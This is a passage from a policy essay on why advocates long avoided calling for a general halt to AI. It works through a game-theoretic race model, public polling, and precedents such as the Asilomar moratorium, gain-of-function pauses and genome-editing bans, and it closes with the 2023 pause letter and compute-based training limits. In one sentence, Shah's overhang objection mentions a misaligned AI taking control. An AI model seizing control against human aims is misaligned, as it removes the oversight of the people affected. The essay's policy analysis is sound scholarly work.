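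She told people who thought a delay futile that even one year would give the world eight billion extra person-years, and that only a tiny part of that time would need to be spent usefully. She added that relations between countries might improve in that time, and that public opinion can change fast, as it did about Covid in February 2020. She suggested to people who did not want to lose AI's benefits that existing kinds of AI, applied to medicine, could do much of what they hoped for, though she acknowledged that others doubted whether narrow AI could deliver as much. Her suggestion resembles the exemptions that made narrow bans easier to accept.

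One of Grace's replies would have made it harder to win support for a halt. Some people feared that ignorant regulators would write bad rules. She answered that such regulators could still slow AI down, because obstructing an activity takes much less understanding than improving it. That may be true, but regulators who don't understand AI could easily hold back the medical systems she wanted to keep.

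### The race as a game

The argument about China and Facebook assumes that if a rival will build advanced AI anyway, it is better to build it first. Grace tested this with a simple game in which two players each decide once whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each player loses 10 units. Without a catastrophe, a player who built alone takes 10 units from the other, and if both built, neither takes anything.

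A lone builder loses 1 whatever happens, loses another 10 with probability *p*, and gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*. The expected result is −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*. The other results are calculated the same way.

| What happens | Your expected result | If *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone build | 9 − 20*p* | 7 | −1 |
| Both players build | −1 − 10*p* | −2 | −6 |
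| The other player alone builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Grace worked out the case of *p* = 0.5 and described the extremes in words. The exact thresholds are a calculation from her numbers. If the other player holds back, building pays when 9 − 20*p* is greater than 0, which means when *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building pays when −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, which means when *p* is below 0.9. That gives three cases:

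- **Below 0.45**, building always pays, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the usual picture of an arms race.
- **Between 0.45 and 0.9**, each player does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build.
- **Above 0.9**, building never pays, even if the other player builds.

So the existence of a rival doesn't by itself justify racing. Anyone who argues that China will build advanced AI anyway also needs to estimate how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. But the median researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is far below 45 per cent, and at that level these payoffs make the game an ordinary arms race.

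Grace said that the payoffs were invented, and that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building AI. Changing that figure alters only the lower threshold, which falls from 0.45 to about 0.08 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units. That is within the median researcher's range. The upper threshold stays at 0.9, because once one player has built AI, the risk of extinction is the same whether or not the other builds it too. A worse catastrophe makes it more attractive for both players to hold back together, but gives neither a reason to hold back if the other builds.

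Holding back together also takes a lot of trust. With her original payoffs and *p* = 0.5, holding back is the better choice only if you are at least 80 per cent sure that the other player will do the same. The players may also disagree about *p*. If one puts it at 0.1 and the other at 0.6, the optimist will build whatever the other does. The pessimist, knowing this, expects to lose 7 units by building and 10 by holding back, and so builds as well. One optimist is enough to start a race, which fits Alexander's worry about Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

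The game therefore supports the people who refused to slow down alone, but not their silence about a mutual halt. In the middle range each player wants to know that the other will hold back, so both have a reason to propose a mutual halt and look for ways to check that it is working. Even an ordinary arms race leaves both players worse off than an enforceable agreement would. People who feared losing the race had a reason to make any halt conditional on the other side's, but they could have asked for a conditional halt in public without stopping anything first.

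The game also has only two players, who choose once, and a second builder adds nothing to the danger. It leaves out safety research, so Grace built a more elaborate model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, AI that nobody had made safe had a 7 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and the rival was putting all its effort into speed. The other side still did best by putting everything into safety and losing the race, because half the benefit of its safety work passed to the rival and made the rival's AI safer. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace presented it as evidence only that the answer isn't obvious, since plausible changes to the numbers can reverse the result.

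### Objections she did not settle

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave two reasons to be sceptical of a slowdown even if it were politically feasible. The first was what safety researchers call an *overhang*. If developers stop training larger models while chips and methods keep improving, they will be able to build much more powerful models when the halt ends, and progress may be more sudden. That might make it easier for an AI system that does not share human aims to take control. Shah's second reason was that a slowdown would probably penalise the more careful developers. If the public demanded limits on "AGI companies", the rules might apply to companies with AGI safety teams but not to competitors who dismissed talk of AGI and said they were only building powerful tools.

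The second objection is about how to write the rules. A limit based on the size of a training run would apply to a company whatever it called its product. The overhang is harder to avoid, because it would follow any temporary halt that did not also restrict chips and research.

Supporters of faster progress also used the overhang argument, and *What just happened?* criticizes them for it. It says people at AI companies defended speeding up whichever part of AI development they worked on by assuming that some other part would limit progress later. If people working on every part argue this way, no part is left to limit progress. It is simpler to assume that earlier work lets people do more later. This is a fair criticism of their argument, but it doesn't address Shah's concern about what would happen when a halt ended.

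Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI, questioned whether Grace was describing a single idea. She had counted many things as slowing AI down, from buying less computing power to moving researchers into safety work and warning the public. He replied that many of these were already happening and that he would not call all of them slowing down. He used the term to mean reducing the rate at which AI's abilities improve, whether or not anyone uses the systems. He doubted that holding back products would do this, because other customers, such as video gamers, had long paid for better chips, and Google treated DeepMind largely as a long-term investment. But he agreed that there was relatively little work on slowing AI in this stricter sense, which is close to a general halt. His criticism therefore narrows Grace's claim but supports the part most relevant here.

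Brundage also argued, in the discussion of his article *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, that governments could justify intervening in existing systems without taking a position on AGI. Someone who was privately worried about AGI could therefore work on rules for current language models and expect good habits to carry over to later systems. This was a respectable strategy, and it may have worked better than openly calling for a halt. But it also meant officials heard worried experts ask for rules on misuse and reckless deployment rather than a halt.

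### Did the public share the reluctance?

Byrnes predicted that voters would be among those opposing a slowdown. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford University, who interviewed 2,387 Americans and matched them to a nationally representative sample of 2,000, of whom 41 per cent supported the development of AI and 22 per cent opposed it.

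Zhang and Dafoe then asked about something closer to AGI. Their chapter *High-level machine intelligence* (2019) defines this as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. Support was lower and opposition higher, with 31 per cent in favour of developing such machines (8 per cent strongly) and 27 per cent opposed. Another 29 per cent were neutral and 12 per cent didn't know.

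More respondents also expected harm than good. High-level machine intelligence would harm humanity, according to 34 per cent, including 12 per cent who chose the worst answer, which mentioned possible human extinction. More than a quarter expected it to do good, but only 5 per cent thought it would be extremely good. AI researchers in an earlier survey had been more hopeful, giving on average a 27 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 9 per cent chance of an extremely bad one. The public also expected the technology much sooner. The median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, whereas the researchers, who were asked about a stricter definition, gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2061.

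These figures don't fit the claim that everybody likes this kind of research. Almost as many Americans opposed developing human-level AI as supported it, at a time when no well-known organisation was campaigning against it. In a British national survey that Grace cites, only two of eight stories about AI's future, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than worried.

But the American survey didn't ask whether the government should stop AI development, or what people would give up to stop it. Horowitz's experiment on autonomous weapons had shown how easily such opinions change once people hear a reason to want the technology. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also don't seem to have connected their fears to policy. Reading a message about AI's threat to humanity did not change their views on military spending on AI or on cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. Many people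 were uneasy about advanced AI, but there is little sign that they would have voted or marched because of it.

Grace's evidence about the public came from taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist who complained at length about the dangers of advanced AI. She inferred that the people who could not be persuaded were mostly intellectuals close to the safety community. A few conversations can't establish that, but her opponents had no better evidence for their view of the public.

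### An untested forecast

Some reasons for not asking for a halt, such as the overhang and the loss of AI's benefits, would have applied even if every government had wanted one. But Byrnes's warning, Alexander's doubts about China and many of the claims that a halt would be futile were predictions about how voters, companies and governments would respond to a proposal that nobody had yet made to them.

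The forecasters had some evidence that governments were unlikely to halt AI. In 2016 the White House had concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Some of Grace's readers also pointed out that governments were still funding gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, after a pandemic had killed millions. These readers doubted that governments would stop something more useful because of a danger nobody had seen. Others replied that the American export controls on chips showed that a government could act drastically on AI, though the controls were meant to keep the United States ahead in the race.

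None of this tested how a general halt would be received. Zhang and Dafoe had not asked about one, and there is no record of a major safety organisation asking a legislature for one before 2023 and being refused. When readers of Grace's essay argued about what the public would accept, one suggested commissioning a proper poll.

The organisations best placed to put a general halt on an official agenda belonged to the safety community. They didn't ask for one because they expected governments to refuse, and the lack of any official debate then made a halt look even more far-fetched, which seemed to confirm their forecast. By contrast, Human Rights Watch asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons even though the leading military powers were likely to reject it, and got a debate within a year.

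Some people had planned to ask for a halt later. One reader of lc's article had opposed calling for a ban because doing so would antagonise the industry, and had expected a ban to become easier as the danger became more obvious. That reader changed sides after concluding that AGI would probably arrive around 2030 rather than 2040, which left less time to wait.

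## Do other technologies and failed narrow proposals fit the explanation?

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a stop to research because of a speculative harm, with no victims and no law to cite, and laboratories around the world complied. That call should have failed if the usual explanation is right. Governments have since restricted risky research on viruses and the editing of human embryos, again before anyone could name a person the research had hurt.

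### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor, a research laboratory near New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he contacted Berg to insist that the experiment stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, told him she would not go ahead. Berg later held off too, because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

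By the summer of 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference that year voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had met. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were the ones they thought most dangerous: experiments that used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

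Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they all observed it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and voted to let the work resume under strict guidelines. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium but had since changed his mind, was among those who voted against.

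*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for MIRI, found that the scientists involved often called the dangers "speculative" and complained of a lack of evidence. Some reasoned from natural selection that an artificial organism would be too weak to spread, while others imagined what would happen if everyone's gut bacteria changed. Assessing the risks properly required expertise in infectious disease that most of them probably lacked. No engineered organism had made anyone ill, and no law dealt with the subject.

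The recombinant DNA case therefore refutes the strong version of the usual explanation, that people take a halt seriously only if there are victims or an existing law. But it fits the explanation in other ways. Berg's group asked for restraint only on certain experiments, which any molecular biologist could recognise, and the rest of genetics carried on. The feared harms, infection and cancer, were also familiar, even if the organisms that might cause them were new.

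Few people had to agree, because not many laboratories could yet do the experiments. The eleven scientists who signed the letter were among the most respected in the field. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the American work, and after Asilomar it made the guidelines a condition of funding. The astronomer Martin Rees argued in 2003 that a voluntary agreement among biologists had become far harder to reach, because there were many more of them and they faced more commercial pressure.

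Commercial pressure already existed in 1974, though. Peter Lobban, another Stanford student, had suggested in 1969 that bacteria with added genes could manufacture human hormones. Yi points out that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Two years later one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. The prospect of profit did not prevent a short halt, but it made the later rules harder to keep. Companies were already competing to sell AI, by contrast, before anyone made a serious proposal for a halt.

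In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It kept them on hold until the following February, when it passed an ordinance regulating them. An elected body with power to act had debated and adopted a halt over a danger that nobody had shown to exist. The National Library of Medicine's history says that none of the controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators in the 1970s became law, which is true of Congress but not of Cambridge. In 2020 the same council banned city departments from using face recognition.

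### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. Scientists do this kind of work, called gain-of-function research, to learn how a natural virus might start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year.

The US government began a longer pause on 17 October 2014. It stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but officials later allowed ten of them to continue. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the government started reviewing risky proposals one at a time. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new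 suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

In July 2014, before the pause, a group of scientists called for a similar halt to experiments that might create pandemic viruses until the risks had been properly compared with the benefits. Another group defended the research. The timing owed a lot to accidents in government laboratories that summer, when dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Neither accident involved a gain-of-function experiment. But they helped the case for a pause by showing that people who promise to be careful sometimes aren't, just as mistakes by number plate readers helped the case against face recognition.

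Even fewer people had to agree to this pause than to the one in 1974. The White House and the health department decided it without a vote in Congress or the consent of any other country. The pause did not bind private funders or foreign laboratories, so it could not prevent others from making a pandemic virus. Like the cities that banned face recognition, the government declined to pay for something. American officials before 2023 could also have refused to fund certain AI research, but this would have achieved little because companies paid for the most capable systems themselves.

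### Heritable genome editing

Governments outlawed heritable genome editing, which changes genes that a person's children will inherit, before anyone could do it reliably. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids its members to deliberately alter the genome of a person's descendants. The convention came 15 years before biologists developed CRISPR, the tool that made such editing practical. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions.

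So governments sometimes restrict a technology before it exists. But this technology was easy to describe, and most countries would lose little by banning it, since couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. Many countries also had laws on fertility treatment or embryo research to which they could add a ban.

Scientists asked for further restraint once CRISPR worked. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran a company developing gene therapies, and four colleagues called on researchers to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory. They worried in part that a public outcry would hold back treatments that edit only a patient's own body cells. The AI researchers who signed the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons had much the same motive for supporting a narrow ban.

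In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Four months later 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos. They suggested five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Laboratory research and treatments for existing patients would continue. The moratorium needed a commitment from every relevant government, and governments have not adopted it. China imprisoned He Jiankui, and most countries that already prohibited the practice kept their bans. Even after the harm had become real, a worldwide agreement was still much harder to get than national laws.

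### Maas's 160 cases

Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and genome editing all come from biology, where researchers are used to safety rules and have a few large funders. Matthijs Maas has looked beyond biology, and described a collection of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He said that many needed much more analysis.

Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog gives examples of technological restraint. The physicist Edward Teller had ideas for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had started or considered. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early national computer network. Maas concludes only that restraint happens more often than people expect, and that people at the time often thought these technologies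 inevitable.

Some of the technologies may not have worked well enough. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in early twentieth-century America to the popular view that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored too little energy, a problem that engineers have only recently solved. The two explanations overlap, because an electric car's short range was one reason drivers thought it unsuitable for touring. But if the battery was the main problem, we can't learn anything about restraint from this case.

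Maas accepts part of this objection. He writes that in some cases the people responsible thought a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that others seem to have resulted from political instability, infighting within institutions or diplomatic haggling. He identifies only a few in which real concern about risk, treaty obligations, reputation or public pressure seems to have been decisive. The 160 cases are therefore leads for historians to investigate and shouldn't be read as a count of successful restraint.

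The research group AI Impacts keeps a smaller collection that partly avoids the problem, because it looks for technologies that people resisted despite their value. It has investigated geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. It estimates that such trials could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives during the Covid pandemic. This estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how much sooner the vaccines would have arrived, but it makes it hard to argue that people gave up nothing valuable.

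Many of Maas's cases also differ from a general halt because a government abandoned its own bomb or aircraft program, often after an internal argument that the public knew little about. A government can adopt this kind of restraint without public debate, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons has been debated for years and still not adopted. Maas lists some conditions that made it easier for one government or institution to stop by itself: the technology took a long time to develop and earned no money in the meantime, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. AI development met these conditions weakly or not at all, mainly because companies could sell each improvement as they made it.

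### A narrow proposal that went nowhere

Thomas Metzinger's proposal tests how much a narrow ban that would require little sacrifice can achieve without the other features. In a 2021 journal article, he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that a conscious machine might suffer and that, because software is easy to copy, people could multiply the suffering enormously before they noticed it. He argued that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, experiences some of its states as bad, and cannot recognise those states as products of its own processing.

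Metzinger's proposed moratorium would have stopped hardly anyone's work in 2021, at least if governments read it as covering only deliberate attempts at machine consciousness. He was also better connected than most philosophers, having served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and the European Parliament's research service had published an earlier version of his idea in 2018. Yet no government or parliament is known to have debated the moratorium before 2023.

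It had few of the other features. The victims would have been machines, which most people did not believe could suffer, and the law protected people and some animals but not software. An official could not have told which projects to stop, because scientists had no agreed test for consciousness. The words "knowingly risks" made this worse, since a strict reader could have applied them to large parts of AI research. When a Google engineer said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, Google rejected the claim and later fired the engineer.

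This failure agrees with the usual explanation, but it also agrees with a different one. No large organisation ever campaigned for Metzinger's moratorium.

### Who chooses the causes?

Charli Carpenter, who ran the 2013 poll on autonomous weapons, argues that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which causes become prominent. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011), she compared landmines and blinding lasers, which campaigners had helped to get banned, with depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons, which they had mostly left alone. She used the links between advocacy groups' websites to identify the most central organisations, and interviewed people in the field about how they chose their causes.

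Carpenter's paired cases suggest that a weapon's own features don't decide whether it attracts a major campaign. Blinding lasers had hardly any victims when the ICRC took them up. Yet neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch led a campaign against depleted uranium, a dense metal that armies use to pierce tanks, although campaigners said its dust had harmed thousands of people. Carpenter concluded that the choices of such central organisations matter more than how many activists care about an issue.

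Autonomous weapons soon provided a further test of Carpenter's argument. Some scholars had been calling for a ban since at least 2004, a small association of scientists and philosophers proposed one in 2010, and the British group Article 36 called for an outright ban in April 2012. Few others paid attention until Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* that November. On the same day, Carpenter wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the presence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC was the "single most important variable" in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She expected the issue to become central to the disarmament agenda. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* reports that nine well-known organisations joined the new campaign's steering committee within a month.

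This is impressive because Carpenter had described the obstacle before it went away. The weapons had no more victims in December 2012 than in October. But since 2004, American drone strikes had made remote killing a familiar subject, and robotics had improved. And Human Rights Watch may have joined because it could see the issue was about to become important, in which case it may have sped up the campaign more than it created it.

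Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, agree that autonomous weapons were, on the merits, a strange choice of campaign issue. The issue had no victims, no leading government and no simple message, and campaigners were already busy with nuclear weapons and the use of explosives in towns. But they doubt that large organisations control the agenda as firmly as Carpenter suggests. They studied six disarmament campaigns through interviews, website links and campaigners' careers, and found that a small group of professionals repeatedly held central positions while moving between employers.

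Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen describe professional campaigners who know arms treaties, UN procedure and each other. When one campaign ends, it is easier for them to point the same coalition at a new weapon than to build a new one, and they compete to some extent to reach a new issue first. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this explains the choice of autonomous weapons better than moral conviction or good timing does. The explanation is a little too flexible, since it doesn't explain why these professionals chose killer robots over another weapon that would have suited their skills equally well.

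The two accounts lead to the same conclusion about a general halt to AI. Disarmament campaigners had no experience of regulating software research and no contacts in a forum responsible for it. Carpenter told a reader of her blog post that Human Rights Watch's mandate requires it to argue from human rights and humanitarian law, so it would have had trouble adopting the cause even if its staff had been convinced. The organisations that specialised in the dangers of advanced AI had decided not to ask for a halt.

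Carpenter's explanation and the usual one are therefore less opposed than they look. Applicable law and recognisable victims may matter mainly because they determine which experienced organisations can take up a cause. Carpenter praised *Losing Humanity* for dropping a mixture of arguments about robots to focus on protecting civilians, the argument most likely to interest humanitarian lawyers and armies. Human Rights Watch could not have done the same for AGI, because it was not a weapon and the rules of war did not cover it.

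Her explanation also accounts better for why a proposal becomes prominent than for why it is thinkable. Depleted uranium never became a famous cause, but the UN General Assembly passed a resolution about its effects in 2007, and Belgium banned ammunition containing it the same year. Sweden had government experts discussing blinding lasers in the 1970s without a campaign behind it. In biology, scientists and funding agencies sponsored the proposals. A proposal seems to need a sponsor with access to an official body, but the sponsor doesn't have to be a large campaigning organisation.

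### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases on five features. Most entries describe the situation when an official body first took a serious interest. The entries for artificial suffering and a general halt describe the situation at the end of 2022, because neither had reached an official body by then. "Known victims" means people whom the technology had already harmed.

| Case | Known victims | Applicable law | Precedent | Low cost | Definable object | Furthest step |
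|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Many | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Treaty, without several major powers |
| Blinding lasers | Very few | General principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty, with the major powers |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Yes | Yes | Not for major powers | No | Official talks; no treaty |
| Police face recognition | None confirmed in public | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | City bans |
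| Recombinant DNA | None | No | Hardly any | Partly: a short delay | Yes | Worldwide voluntary moratorium, then funding rules |
| Gain-of-function research | None confirmed | Safety rules only | Yes | Yes | Mostly | US funding pause of three years |
| Heritable genome editing | None before 2018 | In many countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | National bans; no global moratorium |
| Artificial suffering | None | No | Weak | Yes, if read narrowly | No | Journal article |
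| General halt to AI | None | No | Weak | No | No | Online essay |

Known victims were the least necessary feature. Only the landmine case had many, yet officials also discussed six proposals with few or none. Applicable law helped with weapons, but the recombinant DNA halt succeeded without it. Whether a proposal had a definable object matches the outcomes best. Every proposal that led to a binding rule or an actual stop had at least a roughly definable object. The only proposal that reached an official agenda without one, a ban on autonomous weapons, has produced talks but no treaty.

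The table can't show which features caused the outcomes, because nine cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, and some of the entries could reasonably be different. People who know how a case ended also tend to remember the object as clearer and the sacrifice as smaller than they seemed at the time. The cases aren't independent either, since landmine campaigners went on to campaign against autonomous weapons, and Berg signed both the 1974 letter and the 2019 call for a moratorium on gene-edited babies.

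These cases are also included because they are well known, and proposals usually become well known by having some success. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, a blog post on moratoria that scientists call while they arrange a meeting to discuss the risks, counts at least two such moratoria, though its writer first thought there was only one. Calls for restraint that nobody answered are much harder to find. A fair sample would include many more like Metzinger's, and some of those might have failed even though they had a clear object, asked people to give up little and had a good precedent.

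## Did general halts enter politics when these features changed?

In March 2023, an established organization called for a general halt to AI for the first time. The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 letter had asked only for research. Its new letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable language model, eight days earlier. The letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The proposed pause was a general halt because it would have covered all the most capable systems, although the letter said it did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and work on smaller systems could have continued.

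If the usual explanation is right, something about advanced AI should have changed shortly before general halts entered politics. Most of these features had not changed. The signatories could not point to anyone advanced AI had already harmed or to any law it broke. Their limit was hard to measure because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size. Stopping would also have cost more than in any earlier year. But the danger no longer seemed so distant. Anyone could talk to ChatGPT from November 2022, which came close to the "AGI Sputnik" that Goertzel and Pitt had thought regulation might have to wait for.

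Officials noticed the letter but did not take up its request. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reports that members of Congress were mostly silent in the first days and the White House press secretary pointed to work already under way. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quotes Arati Prabhakar, head of the White House science office, who said she had heard a lot of talk about pulling the plug but was "not sure there is a single plug". When asked the following week whether AI was dangerous, President Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be", according to Fortune (2023).

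The fullest reply was *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), by 12 members of the Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act. They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked for a world summit on AI. In May, American senators asked witnesses at a hearing whether they would support a pause, but the senators had no draft text to consider. Officials now had to respond to the idea of a general halt, but hardly any had it on their agenda.

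People in the AI safety community had predicted ridicule, and the letter drew some. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank behind the Luddite Award, told TechTarget that the letter fed hype and would distract from making AI safe. The larger fear, that asking for a halt would ruin the chances of milder rules, looks mistaken in Europe, where the legislators who rejected the pause cited the letter when they promised rules for the most capable models.

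### A limit that officials could measure

Lawmakers soon had a better limit than "more powerful than GPT-4", based on training compute. A language model consists mainly of *parameters*, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that software has split into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total number of operations is roughly:

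training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues used this approximation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study that produced Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.4 × 10¹² tokens gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, within about 2 per cent of the budget they reported.

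The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities. Chinchilla's training took one-seventeenth of that. A developer who kept Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens to each parameter would reach the threshold with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

Advocates of a halt have adopted the same measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training models above a set ceiling. The strictest ceiling, 10²⁴ floating-point operations, is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That is slightly less than developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025.

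| Training compute | What lies at that level |
|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020), by the formula above |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | Chinchilla (2022) |
| 10²⁴ | Strictest proposed ceiling |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold for extra duties, and the ceiling in another proposal |
| 10²⁶ | Former American threshold for reporting a training run |
| 10²⁷ | Ceiling in two further proposals |

Supporters of a halt therefore propose compute limits that differ by a factor of a thousand, but each limit is a specific number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the advantages of such a limit. Officials have fairly reliable ways of measuring compute, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the operator of a data centre may be able to check it. A compute limit answers much of the 2016 objection that nobody could define what a law on AI would cover.

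The main objection is that training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests because it had learned from more text. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. At the fastest, it would take less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

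Developers can also add ability after training, for example by letting a model run longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does enough extra computation when people use it. Existing thresholds don't count that computation. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

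*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for using compute as the trigger for a pause, proposes that experts meet regularly to revise the limit. They would have reason to lower it as better methods make smaller training runs dangerous, but also to raise it as growing budgets push more developers over it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to exceed the EU's threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

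This objection is more serious for a long halt than for the six months the letter requested. Barnett's range of estimates implies that training would become between 1.7 and 8 times as efficient in six months. Over several years, a ceiling on compute would fail unless governments also restricted the research that makes training more efficient, as Barnett proposes. A rule about large computers would then also limit what scientists may study, which Joy's critics had found so hard to accept.

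The American reporting rule dates from October 2023 and the AI Act from 2024, both after the letter, which doesn't fit the idea that a definable object got the halt discussed. Compute thresholds made a halt easier to draft once people were already arguing about it, but governments have also used them for much milder purposes. The American rule, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, only required developers to report. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can keep a dangerous model from European customers, but it can't stop an American company from training one in the United States.

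### Did the danger seem less speculative?

Expert warnings became blunter soon after the pause letter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none had signed the pause letter, and their companies kept developing AI.

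AI researchers also came to expect advanced AI sooner, but not to think it more deadly. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. The researchers' combined answers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, whereas a similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. The 2023 survey predates most of what current systems can do.

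Public opinion moved at about the same time. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025. Almost all of the change came within a year of ChatGPT's release, which supports the idea that people had to see a capable system before they worried about it. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, so some respondents may have been thinking of job applications or fake videos.

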